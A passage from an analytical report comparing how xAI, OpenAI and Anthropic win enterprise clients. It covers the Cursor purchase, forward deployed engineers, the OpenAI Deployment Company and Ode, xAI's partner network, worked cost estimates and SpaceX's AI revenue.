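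The November ranking has no scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 models, probably because OpenAI was withholding new models from Cursor at the time. The best recent comparison on a single test is therefore from September, when Fable 5.1 scored 51.8% on CursorBench 4.0, Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.7%. But GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's best model by then, so these scores don't show that Grok was ahead of OpenAI in coding.

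Grok's costs are surprising because xAI charges so little per token (a short piece of text). *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) lists Grok 4.7's prices as $2 per million tokens it reads and $6 per million it writes. Cursor reports that Grok 4.7 averages 90,268 tokens and 110 steps per task at extra high effort. Even if xAI charged the higher price for all those tokens, they would account for only about 54 cents of the $10.19.

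Most of the rest is presumably reading. At each step, an agent has to read the code and the record of what it has already done. Text it has read before is discounted, but the cost still adds up over 110 steps. Gergely reports that writing makes up only 0.6% of the tokens Cursor uses when this repeated reading is counted. A client comparing suppliers should therefore compare the cost of finished tasks. On that measure, Opus 5.5 scored higher than Grok 4.7 for less than half the cost.

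### Claude inside Grok Bot

On 7 October Musk wrote on X that Grok Bot would also use rivals' models, picking whichever model suited each job best. He named Claude Opus 5.5, along with Midjourney for images and Suno for music (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). He didn't say which tasks would go to Claude.

Musk was doing much what Shift4 had done when it bought Grok for some jobs and Claude for others. Offering Claude alongside Grok is a sensible way for xAI to keep clients who would otherwise leave for a better model. The client deals with one supplier and doesn't need to keep track of which model is best. xAI keeps the subscription but has to pay Anthropic for Claude's share of the work. The two companies were already doing business, since Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX.

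If Grok Bot sends a customer's complaint to Claude, a second company may be handling that customer's data, and the client's lawyers will want to know on what terms. When a company reports that Grok Bot has saved it money, that is also no longer good evidence about Grok, because Claude may have done part of the work.

### Which models Cursor's customers use

Cursor gave xAI access to far more companies than xAI's engineers could have visited. By December 2025, Cursor had over 1 million daily users and 50,000 business customers, according to Contrary Research. xAI's corporate sales group had little more than a dozen people at the time. A programmer can start using Cursor for $20 a month, according to Amplifying, without an office visit or contract negotiations.

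But these customers had chosen Cursor, not Grok, and could keep using Cursor without selecting a Grok model. Two sets of figures from the summer of 2026 give some idea of which models they used.

Jellyfish, which measures how software teams use AI, found that Grok 4.5's share of Cursor users rose 11.2 percentage points between June and July. Claude Sonnet 5's share rose 5.5 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose 4.7. This is a fast start, but Grok 4.5 was new that month and had almost no users to lose. Jellyfish may also count someone who tried it once the same as someone who used it all day.

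Claude models accounted for about 85% of the AI spending that Vantage's *Model index* recorded in part of August, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0% for Grok 4.5 used through Cursor. The index covers more than Cursor's customers, so its figures don't measure Grok's share inside Cursor. Spending figures also understate how much people use cheap models. If 20 programmers each spend $10 on Grok and 20 others each spend $90 on Claude, Grok has half the users but 10% of the spending.

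Cursor's pricing also encourages customers to use Grok. Its *Introducing Grok 4.6* offered customers twice the usual included use, and its subscriptions include "significant usage" of Grok 4.7. Programmers who pick Grok because it is already paid for may be happy with it without preferring it to Claude at full price. There seems to be no public breakdown of Cursor's use by model since the purchase.

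### What happened when OpenAI tried to leave

Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) cited earlier violations by Twitter and xAI, and said Musk had admitted xAI's violation under oath.

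Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", but Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the problem. Within hours, Anthropic said it would increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor, according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Losing OpenAI would have removed little of Cursor's traffic, since OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of it, according to Cursor's response as summarised by Tunguz. But customers may value a choice they rarely use, particularly when a rival's next model might be the best. The market research firm IDC (2026) expected the loss to weaken Cursor's competitive position and make it more dependent on Anthropic, even though it thought Grok 4.6 was underrated in coding.

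OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting off access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, with stronger protections around how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. OpenAI didn't describe the protections in detail. One obvious worry is that xAI could train Grok on the answers OpenAI's models give Cursor's users.

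SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build in the same week that xAI secured a rival's models for the product. Grok Build was already the name of the xAI coding tool that had uploaded too much of its users' code in July.

### Whether Cursor opened doors

Cursor clearly gave xAI a better way into companies' software teams than visiting engineers had, but it was losing ground when xAI bought it. Bratton reports that the move to Claude Code had in many cases come at the expense of Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributed 77% of coding agents' visible output in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to Claude Code, and about 14% to Cursor and Replit Agent together. These figures are only a rough guide because companies keep most of their code private and the count uses different units for different agents.

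It is less clear that Cursor helps xAI sell to the rest of a company. The manager who buys a code editor usually has no say over customer support or research into why merchants leave. Cursor also doesn't replace the kind of work xAI's engineers did at Shift4. An existing contract might help an xAI salesperson get a meeting, but there don't seem to be any reports of a Cursor customer later buying Grok for other work.

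Through Cursor, a company can be a client of both xAI and Anthropic. Shift4 hasn't said whether its programmers use Claude Code or reach Claude through another tool. If that tool is Cursor, xAI has been earning money from Shift4's coding since August, even though Shift4 chose Claude for the job.

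## How OpenAI and Anthropic place engineers with clients

OpenAI already had forward deployed engineers when xAI's team began work at Shift4 in late 2025. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) covered the job at OpenAI that August and noted that hiring for it had picked up across the industry since around the start of the year. In its story on Shift4, Techzine reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking steps to place engineers with potential clients.

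### OpenAI's own engineers

These engineers alternate between a client's team and the supplier's core product team, according to Orosz. For example, an engineer who discovers while working at a bank that the model misreads a certain kind of table can return to the product team and help fix the product for every bank.

The best account of the size of OpenAI's team is 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, a Chinese summary of a 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Arnaud Fournier led more than 100 of these engineers at OpenAI before moving to its new services company. 赵 writes that Fournier led them for four years, but the team would then predate ChatGPT, so four years may be Fournier's whole time at OpenAI.

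OpenAI usually places one to five engineers with a client. They stay for a few months to several years. Their work ranges from a proof of concept (a rough test of whether an idea can work) to deploying a finished system across the company.

### The Deployment Company

In March 2026 OpenAI was planning what Techzine called a "deployment arm" with private equity firms, which buy businesses, try to make them more profitable and sell them a few years later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) reported on 16 March, four days before its story about xAI's engineers, that the investors would put in about $4 billion. The venture would be worth roughly $10 billion before their investment.

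The plan went ahead at about that size. OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company on 11 May, with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and system integrators (companies that connect a client's different computer systems). TPG leads the group, followed by Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield. Other investors include Goldman Sachs, SoftBank, the Spanish bank BBVA, and the consultancies McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company.

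OpenAI owns a majority of the company and controls it. That fits the reported price, since investing $4 billion in a business worth $10 billion beforehand would buy about 29% of it. Private Equity Wire's *OpenAI launches $10bn AI deployment venture with PE partners* also values the company at $10 billion, excluding the committed capital.

The investors may not have taken much risk. During the talks, OpenAI offered them a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and early access to new models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lures private equity firms with guaranteed returns in race against Anthropic*, which cites Reuters. If the 17.5% is a yearly rate, that is $700 million a year on $4 billion. A guarantee would make the investment more like a loan to OpenAI, but OpenAI didn't mention one in its announcement, so the final terms may be different.

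OpenAI staffed the Deployment Company mostly by buying other firms. It agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 suitable staff, whose clients included Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. In July the Deployment Company moved to buy a second firm, Northslope (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*). That gave it several hundred engineers, according to 赵, and OpenAI was also lending it some of OpenAI's own.

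Apart from the clients that came with Tomoro, the Deployment Company was still choosing its first customers at that point. It planned to favour companies that had worked with OpenAI for a long time. A job starts with a study of where AI could be most valuable. The client's managers and the engineers then pick a few processes to rebuild. OpenAI's announcement gives no price or minimum contract.

### A credit-risk tool at BBVA

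BBVA's own team had been working for months on an AI application to analyse credit risk, the chance that a borrower won't repay. The tool was right less than 60% of the time.

OpenAI provided one engineer, who proposed a new design that included a group of AI agents whose only job was to review the other agents' work. Accuracy rose to 80%, according to 赵, whose account draws on an interview with Fran Martínez López, the head of risk transformation at BBVA.

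A model's answers can improve when another model checks them. Suppose the first agent answers 100 questions about borrowers and gets 60 right. A reviewer that compares each figure with the company's accounts spots 30 of the 40 mistakes and sends them back, and the first agent corrects 20 of them, bringing the total to 80. This only works if the reviewer catches mistakes that the first agent can't detect on its own. If both misread the same footnote, the reviewer will approve the wrong answer.

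An accuracy of 80% is a big improvement, but a bank can't rely on the tool for lending decisions without supervision. In 1,000 cases, the old tool would have made more than 400 mistakes and the new one would make 200. Nobody can tell in advance which answers will be wrong, so a credit analyst has to check all the ones that matter. The tool could still save a lot of time if checking an answer is much faster than working it out, but BBVA hasn't published how much time or money it saved, how it defined a correct answer, or how long the engineer stayed.

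BBVA has also invested in the Deployment Company. The engineer's work may well be why, but the bank now has a financial interest in describing that work favorably. xAI's results at Starlink have much the same weakness as evidence.

### Anthropic's engineers and Ode

Anthropic has its own engineers who work with clients, and Garvan Doyle heads forward deployed engineering for the Americas. The company doesn't seem to have published how many of these engineers it has or how much a client must spend to get one.

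More is public about the services company Anthropic helped set up. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), published on 4 May, a week before OpenAI's announcement, named Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs as partners. The company would serve mid-sized businesses, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build AI systems themselves. In Anthropic's example, engineers would sit down with clinicians at a network of doctors' practices to find out which paperwork takes up their day, then build tools that fit the software the clinicians already use.

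The company launched as Ode with Anthropic on 15 July, according to Hellman & Friedman (2026). The other backers are Apollo, General Atlantic, GIC, Leonard Green and Sequoia Capital. Ode is built around Fractional AI, an engineering firm it bought in May, and Fractional's founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, run Ode. Millward (2026) reported in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* that Ode bought Casper Studios, another AI services firm, in August.

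Ode has $1.5 billion in commitments. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman pledged about $300 million each, and Ode had a team of roughly 160 by August, according to PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026). OpenAI controls the Deployment Company, but Anthropic owns only about a fifth of Ode if stakes are proportional to commitments. Anthropic's influence is probably greater than its share, because its engineers work inside Ode's teams and Ode builds mainly on Claude.

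Ode also uses rivals' models when Claude can't do a job, according to *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026). This makes it a little more like a consultancy than xAI's team appears to be. Lichtenberg (2026) argued in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* that the venture makes Anthropic a direct competitor of the world's largest consulting firms.

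Some of those firms also sell Claude. Accenture, Deloitte and PwC belong to Anthropic's partner network, and Anthropic expects such firms to keep leading the work for the largest companies. OpenAI has put $150 million into a similar network that includes Accenture, Bain and Boston Consulting Group. Accenture, which helps both suppliers, can reach far more companies than a few hundred engineers can.

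### An onboarding agent at LogicGate

LogicGate sells software that companies use to manage risks and prove they comply with regulations. Before a new customer can start using it, someone has to set up the customer's rules, approvals and reports. This setup took 120 days.

Ode built an AI agent that cut the time to 90 days or less, for a fixed fee of a few million dollars, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026). Le Fil IA is a French site that publishes AI-written articles, and the details seem to come from The Information, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

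Ode with Anthropic and LogicGate announced the project on 27 July, according to *Ode with Anthropic*, a company profile on the jobs site Simplify. LogicGate planned to launch the agent publicly at the end of November. Taylor said in the joint announcement that Ode had worked with LogicGate "for a while now", so the work may have started well before July. The announcement doesn't specify how many engineers were involved or whether they worked in LogicGate's offices. A job advert for Fractional AI describes client teams of two to five engineers and a product manager.

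The value of saving 30 days depends on whether customers are waiting. Suppose LogicGate's staff can set up 20 customers at a time, and each customer pays $100,000 a year. At 120 days per setup, they can finish about 61 customers a year, and at 90 days about 81. If customers are waiting, the 20 extra could repay a $3 million fee within two years. If none are waiting, LogicGate only gets its money a month earlier from each of the 61, which is worth about $500,000 a year at best.

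LogicGate can also sell the agent to other companies, because it owns all the intellectual property. Most of Ode's clients own the software Ode builds for them and can resell it without paying royalties. Under xAI's standard terms, xAI owns what it develops unless the client negotiates different terms. A client that wants to sell the result, or hire someone else to maintain it, would prefer Ode's arrangement.

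Diego Panama, LogicGate's chief executive, said his company chose Ode because its engineers understood that an AI agent needs context, and that LogicGate's experience and data set it apart. Shift4's chief executive had praised xAI for the data it could bring from X, while Panama praised Ode for making good use of data LogicGate already had, which is probably what most companies need.

### Why private equity firms are useful partners

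AI companies normally have to persuade businesses one at a time, but a private equity firm can introduce them to dozens. OpenAI's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and Anthropic (2026) announced that its venture would have access to a network of hundreds. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) called such firms a "built-in distribution channel", particularly to mid-sized companies that lack the skills to set up AI themselves. If one in ten of the 2,000 businesses sponsored by OpenAI's partners bought a $3 million project, the sales would total $600 million.

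The owners have a strong reason to make the introduction. Buyers often price a company as a multiple of its yearly profit. If an AI system saves a manufacturer $2 million a year and a buyer will pay 12 times profit, the manufacturer will sell for $24 million more. A private equity firm that expects to sell in three years will gladly let the manufacturer spend $3 million on engineers, while a family that never plans to sell may prefer to wait until the software is cheaper.

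Companies with the same owner may also have similar problems. If engineers build a program that reads suppliers' invoices for one manufacturer, much of it should work for another, and the owner can tell the engineers which of its companies to go to next. The first client's results are also easier to check because the owner can see both companies' accounts.

The ventures still need enough engineers to serve the clients they are introduced to. If the Deployment Company had 300 engineers in teams of three, and each job took six months, it could serve 200 clients a year and would need ten years to serve 2,000. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported in November that the ventures were still working out how to hire enough engineers and how to charge clients. Fewer than 10% of Ode's clients pay a bonus tied to results, according to Le Fil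 IA, and Ode wants that share to grow.

At least two private equity firms declined to join either venture because they worried about the economics and flexibility, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic*. Thoma Bravo, a large firm that stayed out, doubted the ventures' long-term profits and pointed out that many of its companies were already using AI tools, which a firm can buy without owning part of the supplier.

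### Whether these clients choose freely

A company with a private equity owner may find it hard to turn down a supplier that the owner has invested in. Lipe writes in the blog post *Fifteen billion dollars says you are out of time* that such companies "are having it installed". A news report on the March talks, carried by LexisNexis, is better evidence. Under the proposed terms, OpenAI's investors would get influence over how companies they owned used its technology.

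Owners press their companies to use AI. Vista, a private equity firm with more than 85 companies, requires each one to submit goals for generative AI and figures for the expected benefits, according to Bain & Company's *Global Private Equity Report*. A chief executive who has to set those goals will probably buy some AI product. But Vista isn't among the named backers of either venture, and requiring companies to use AI doesn't mean requiring them to buy it from Ode.

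Chamberlain, which makes garage-door openers, is harder to judge because its owner, Blackstone, helped found Ode and profits if Ode looks successful. Ode's engineers work there in teams of three on a "digital doorman" service that uses home cameras to recognise familiar faces and announce packages. Chamberlain now forecasts $500 million a year from this business by 2030, compared with a ceiling of $160 million before the work began, according to Parekh (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal.

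Blackstone would usually lose money by forcing a bad project on Chamberlain. Suppose Chamberlain pays Ode $3 million for software that turns out to be useless, and Ode makes a $600,000 profit. Blackstone would gain $120,000 through a one-fifth stake in Ode but lose up to $3 million through Chamberlain.

That reply is weaker if investors value Ode by its sales instead of its profits. At ten times yearly revenue, $3 million in repeat business would add $30 million to Ode's value, and Blackstone's one-fifth stake would gain $6 million, twice what Chamberlain lost. Dina reported that Taylor told TechCrunch Ode could one day be a trillion-dollar company, so its backers are presumably thinking about growth as well as fees. Chamberlain and the stake in Ode may also belong to different Blackstone funds, in which case one group of investors could lose money while another gains.

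There is no public report of an owner forcing a company to hire either venture. Ode also sells to businesses its backers don't own, as Quartz (2026) reported it would from the start. It had several dozen clients by November. Goldman Sachs has invested in both ventures, so it has little reason to push its companies towards one of them. Apollo is even less exclusive, since it backs Ode, financed chips for xAI and used Grok alongside other models.

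A private equity owner is entitled to choose its companies' suppliers, just as Shift4's chief executive chose Grok for his staff. The main problem is that outsiders can learn little from such a choice. Chamberlain's contract is no better evidence that Ode beats its competitors than Starlink's is that xAI does.

### How the three suppliers compare

xAI is much the hardest of the three to assess, because it has published so little about its team.

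| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who work with clients | Several hundred, including the Deployment Company | About 160 people at Ode; Anthropic's own number not public | Not public |
| Usual team for one client | One to five engineers | Two to five engineers and a product manager at Ode | Not public |
| Minimum contract | Not public | Not public; LogicGate paid a few million dollars | Not public; Shift4's contract was worth several million |
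| Outside investors in a services company | More than $4 billion; OpenAI has control | About $1.2 billion, plus $300 million from Anthropic | No such company reported |

xAI's contract with Shift4 was about the same size as Ode's with LogicGate, so xAI wasn't obviously cheaper or more ambitious. LogicGate wanted a new agent to build into its product, while xAI's engineers were trying to replace a competitor that Shift4 already used. OpenAI's Deployment Company planned to start with OpenAI's existing customers, which include more than a million businesses. xAI had few corporate customers in early 2026 and had to use its engineers to find new ones, which is riskier because a visit may end without a sale.

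Only xAI can bundle posts from X with its model and engineers, though LogicGate would have had little use for the posts. OpenAI promises that its engineers can build for models it hasn't released yet. For example, if an insurer needs to search 400-page contracts, an engineer who knows the next model will read a whole contract at once can avoid spending a month on software to split them up. A consultancy might not know that, but Anthropic's and xAI's engineers could have the same advantage with their own models. Anthropic's advantage is Claude, at least for software teams, and a client that already uses Claude for coding may find it easier to let Anthropic's engineers build other things on it.

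All three companies have to convince clients that it's safe to let an AI company see how their business works. Parekh reported that Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, has been warning chief executives that the AI labs will absorb their data and eventually compete with them. Karp sells a rival service, but the fear is reasonable. In August Anthropic was requiring business customers of its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it considered essential for catching sophisticated attacks. OpenAI was previewing a way to look for misuse without keeping the data, and xAI already sold an option with no retention. A bank with very strict data rules could therefore have had good reason to prefer Grok or ChatGPT to the best version of Claude, however good Anthropic's engineers were.

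## The partner programme and the cost of on-site engineers

xAI has to pay the engineers it sends to a prospective client whether or not the client signs anything. In October 2026 it announced another way to get Grok into companies, using engineers on other firms' payrolls. SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026), published on 22 October, opened a programme for firms that build products and services with Grok. More than 130 companies had already taken part in its early-access phase.

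The programme has two kinds of member. Transformation Partners help clients deploy Grok across a whole company, while Marketplace Partners build plugins that connect Grok to software the clients already use. An insurer might hire a Transformation Partner to build a tool that sorts its claims letters, and the tool might connect to the insurer's database through a Marketplace Partner's plugin.

### Who joined

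xAI's launch page profiles the consultancy Bain & Company, the chipmaker Nvidia, and two companies that store and analyse business data, Databricks and Snowflake, according to EconoTimes' *zeb Says It Joined SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026). A Chinese financial site, in 东方财富网's *Grok加速商业化* (2026), adds Apollo, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and Galatiq, which supplies companies with forward deployed engineers to put Grok to work.

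Apollo and Nvidia had worked with Musk's businesses for some time, so their membership shows little about Grok's appeal to companies without such ties. Membership also isn't exclusive. Apollo backs Ode, Anthropic's services company, and Bain has invested in OpenAI's Deployment Company.

Cursor seems to have done more than Musk's friendships to build the programme. Scott Blahauvietz runs AI sales at Ahead, a Chicago firm that sells and installs technology for large companies. He told Kovar (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*, that Ahead joined because it had been a Cursor partner before the purchase. He didn't think xAI had had "a very mature partner program" of its own, and he credited Cursor with much of the new one. Ashley Hickey, the executive who appears to run it, previously managed Cursor's North American partners. So the purchase gave xAI relationships with firms that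 sell to big companies, which figures on how many programmers choose Grok wouldn't measure.

Cursor's influence also shows in what the partners plan to sell. Tech Mahindra, an Indian IT services company, will use xAI's coding tools to modernise old software for banks, telecoms companies and technology firms, according to Rediff's *Tech Mahindra And SpaceXSI Join Forces For AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). Bain's contribution to the launch page is also about software development. Business Standard's *Coforge joins SpaceX partner network to deploy Grok solutions for clients* (2026) reported that Coforge, another Indian firm, joined in November to build Grok applications for particular industries and fit them into clients' systems. None of this work obviously needs posts from X.

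### Training, and who answers for a failure

xAI offers partners a Forward Deployed Engineer accreditation, and it has trained engineers at more than 30 organisations. It doesn't seem to have published a syllabus, the number of engineers trained, or what they have to do to pass. The title could mean anything from an online course to several weeks alongside xAI's own staff. A client would learn more by asking how many Grok systems an engineer has put into daily use, and whom that engineer can call at xAI when something breaks.

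Each kind of partner has three tiers. Kovar reports that Transformation Partners' tiers depend on experience and customers' success, and Blahauvietz also mentions the number of engineers. Counting engineers gives partners a reason to train many of their staff, whether or not they have Grok projects for them.

The contract between xAI and its partners doesn't appear to be public either, so it isn't clear who has to pay when a deployment fails. Suppose a partner builds the insurer's letter-sorting program, and it starts filing complaints as new claims. The partner may have given Grok poor instructions, xAI may have updated the model, or the insurer's staff may have changed the form that customers fill in. The insurer would probably have one contract with the partner for the work and another with xAI for the use of Grok, and each supplier could blame the other.

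An insurer that used xAI's own engineers would have only one company to deal with, though the contract might still limit what xAI owed. With a partner, the insurer could ask for a clause that makes the partner responsible for the finished program, including faults in Grok. The partner might refuse or charge more, because it has no control over xAI's updates. A practical compromise is to agree on a set of test letters before launch and run them again after every change. If the program passes before an update to Grok and fails after it, the update is probably the cause.

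The insurer would also need to settle who owns the program. xAI's standard terms cover what xAI develops, so they don't determine who owns code written by a consultant.

### What a visit costs

Neither xAI nor its clients have published the cost of a visit, but a rough estimate is possible. If xAI sends four engineers for three months and each costs the company $400,000 a year, the visit would cost a quarter of $1.6 million, or $400,000. A contract would have to bring in at least that much to cover the visit.

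xAI also has to pay for the computing that the client uses. Gross margin is the share of a sale left after direct costs of this kind. Assume it is 50% before counting the engineers. A $3 million contract then leaves $1.5 million, or $1.1 million after the engineers. A $300,000 pilot leaves only $150,000, so xAI loses $250,000 on it. xAI breaks even on a contract of $800,000, because half of that is exactly the cost of the visit.

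That makes the smaller Wall Street pilots, at a few hundred thousand dollars each, poor candidates for a team of four. A loss can still be worthwhile if the pilot leads to a larger contract. If the follow-on contract is worth $2 million and needs no more engineers, it brings in $1 million after computing costs. At a loss of $250,000 per pilot, xAI would then break even if one pilot in four led to such a contract.

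The $400,000 is hard to check. SpaceXAI's *Client Partner*, a job advertisement, offers $135,000 to $240,000, but the job is selling advertising on X. Adding 25% to the top of that range for benefits and payroll taxes gives $300,000. X has also advertised for a forward deployed engineer to work with companies that use its API, and it wants someone who can write production code and has at least five years of technical work with customers. Such a person probably costs more than a salesperson, particularly once shares, flights and hotels are included, so $400,000 is plausible but unconfirmed. The break-even contract would fall to $600,000 if the true figure were $300,000, and rise to $1.2 million if it were $600,000.

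A 50% margin may be too high for some products, since Musk said in November that serving one Grok Bot user had cost far too much relative to revenue. At a 20% margin, xAI would need a $2 million contract to pay for the same visit.

Both calculations hold only if every visit ends in a sale. If one visit in three succeeds, each signed contract has to cover the cost of three visits, or $1.2 million of engineers' time, and the break-even contract rises to $2.4 million. Shift4's contract, at several million dollars, may have been close to the smallest that justifies this way of selling.

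Costs should fall as xAI reuses its work. If the second insurer needs two engineers instead of four, the visit costs $200,000 and pays for itself on a $400,000 contract. With only one engineer, even the $300,000 pilot would make a $50,000 profit. But the savings depend on finding clients with similar problems, and a payments company worried about losing merchants has little in common with a bank that wants help reading loan agreements.

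### When a partner is cheaper

A partner pays its own engineers and charges the client for their time. xAI gives up some of the income from Grok if it pays the partner a commission, but it avoids most of the cost of a failed visit. xAI hasn't published what partners earn, so the commission in the table, 20% of the Grok contract, is an assumption. The other figures are the same as before, with every visit ending in a sale.

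| Grok contract | xAI keeps, using its own engineers | xAI keeps, using a partner |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | –$250,000 | $90,000 |
| $800,000 | $0 | $240,000 |
| $2 million | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| $3 million | $1.1 million | $900,000 |

On these assumptions, xAI should send its own engineers to clients worth more than $2 million and leave the rest to partners. If only one visit in three succeeds, the threshold rises to $6 million, because the partner pays for the failures. This gives a supplier with few corporate clients and an uncertain success rate a strong reason to want partners.

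Partners also let xAI grow much faster. To serve 200 clients a year with teams of four, each staying three months, xAI would need 200 engineers at a cost of $80 million a year. It would have to hire them before it knew whether it would have that many clients. If the 30 organisations had trained ten engineers each, xAI could call on 300 people without adding any to its payroll, although most would be busy with other suppliers' products much of the time.

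Using a partner may leave the client worse off, because xAI might not charge for a visit it hopes will win a contract, but a consultancy usually will. Four consultants working 500 hours each at $250 an hour cost $500,000, which makes little sense for a company that plans to spend $300,000 on Grok. Partners will therefore have to do small jobs with fewer people or reuse software they have already built. The technology services firm zeb, which joined at the launch, says its Substrate system helps companies introduce xAI's products, connect them to existing operations and expand their use. If Substrate works as described, it could reduce the hours a small client pays for.

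### What xAI gives up

A partner has less reason than xAI to recommend Grok. Blahauvietz said Ahead usually works with one of the big cloud companies and could combine xAI's coding assistant with that company's model. That suits a client that wants more than one model, but a partner may then win a large project that uses Grok for only a small part of the work.

Kelly Yeh, president of Phalanx Technology Group, a Virginia firm that installs and secures clients' systems, had not yet worked with xAI but planned to. Yeh told Kovar it was smart to consider a partnership with Musk, "arguably the most successful businessperson on the planet". Musk's reputation can evidently attract partners who have had no dealings with him. Still, Yeh expected to recommend Microsoft's Copilot to many clients and saw Grok as an option for people who didn't want to deal with Anthropic, Microsoft or Google. A firm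 like this could bring xAI clients that xAI would never have found itself, but it probably won't try as hard to replace a client's existing chatbot as xAI's own team did at Shift4.

xAI's engineers should also know the product better, including what the next model will be able to do. xAI promises its partners training, tools and support, which may narrow the gap, but how much depends on how quickly a partner can reach someone who knows.

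The lessons that engineers bring back may be the biggest loss. In an undated job advertisement, xAI asks an enterprise engineer to find gaps in the product from customers' experience and rank them by how much revenue fixing them could bring. The engineer also helps plan what xAI builds next and adjusts the system prompt to improve the model's performance. X expects its forward deployed engineer to argue for customers' needs inside the company and to turn solved problems into public guides.

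xAI can do this without training on a client's data. Suppose its engineer at an insurer notices that Grok treats any letter containing the word "claim" as a new claim, even when the customer is complaining about an old one. The engineer can leave the real letters at the insurer and describe the mistake to colleagues, who invent a few hundred letters that could cause the same mistake and use them to test or train the next model.

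A consultant who finds the same mistake will probably add an instruction to the insurer's program without reporting the mistake to xAI. The consultancy may even prefer to keep the fix to itself, because it charges for knowing how to get good results from Grok. xAI could require partners to report common failures, or reward those that do with a higher tier. Blahauvietz said the tiers take account of "customer metrics", but it isn't known whether reports of the model's mistakes count.

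Working through a partner also makes confidentiality harder, because another company may see the client's data. Yeh said every client's top question was how to stop private data from leaking. The client would need a separate promise from the consultancy not to train models on its data.

### Clients won through partners

The public evidence so far is mostly about partners and their plans. SpaceXSI wrote at the launch that they were already helping customers in every industry, "from startups to Fortune 20 companies" (the 20 largest American companies by revenue), but didn't name any. EconoTimes noted that zeb's announcement included no customer names, contract terms or measured results. Blahauvietz described combinations of products that Ahead "could provide".

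Some of the unnamed customers may not be new. Ahead was working with Cursor before xAI owned it, so a company that bought Cursor through Ahead in the spring could have become a joint customer of xAI in August without deciding anything about Grok. A company counts as a client won by the programme only if it started paying for Grok after a partner introduced Grok or built something with it.

Even then, it would be hard to tell who made the sale. A bank that already pays Tech Mahindra to maintain its software might accept Grok because it trusts Tech Mahindra, much as a company owned by Blackstone might accept Ode.

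## Revenue and client numbers after March 2026

If xAI's engineers, partners and purchase of Cursor are winning clients, its revenue should eventually rise. SpaceX has reported its revenue every quarter since it went public in June 2026. Its AI revenue has grown greatly, but most of that growth has little to do with companies choosing Grok, because the figure also includes X's advertising and data-centre capacity rented to other AI companies.

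### Two figures for 2025

Bloomberg put xAI's revenue at about $500 million for 2025 and expected about $2 billion for 2026. SpaceX's prospectus gives $3.2 billion for 2025, but that covers its whole AI segment, including X, so both figures could be right. Of the $3.2 billion, $1.844 billion came from advertising. The other $1.357 billion came from "AI Solutions & Infrastructure", a category that covers much more than Grok.

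The same line shows $638 million for 2023, although Grok only reached the public in the last two months of that year. Most of the money must have come from older X products, such as paid accounts and data sales. If those products still brought in about as much in 2025, roughly $700 million would be left for Grok and anything else xAI sold, which is at least in the same range as Bloomberg's figure.

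Individuals probably paid much of this revenue. Social Media Today, citing the prospectus, reports that SuperGrok, the consumer version of the chatbot, has about 1.9 million paid subscribers and X Premium has 4.4 million. If SuperGrok subscribers pay an average of $20 a month, which is my assumption, they would pay $456 million a year. SuperGrok probably had fewer subscribers for most of 2025, but companies would still account for little of the revenue.

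Revenue from AI Solutions & Infrastructure grew by $465 million in 2025. Subscriptions to X and Grok accounted for $365 million of that growth, so revenue from everything else in the category, including the API and government contracts, grew by only about $100 million. Sales to businesses could have grown by more than that if revenue from another product, such as X's data, was shrinking.

The prospectus has no separate figure for Grok subscriptions or the API, as the newsletter The Innovation Attorney pointed out. One unnamed customer, probably the US government, provided 20.9% of SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 and bought from all three of its segments, but SpaceX doesn't say how much that customer spent on AI. Starlink's use of Grok doesn't add to SpaceX's total revenue, because a company can't count payments between its own divisions as revenue.

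SpaceX told investors that AI made up $26.5 trillion of the markets open to it, mostly in business applications, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Its $1,357 million in 2025 was about 1/20,000 of that.

### From $818 million to $7.56 billion in six months

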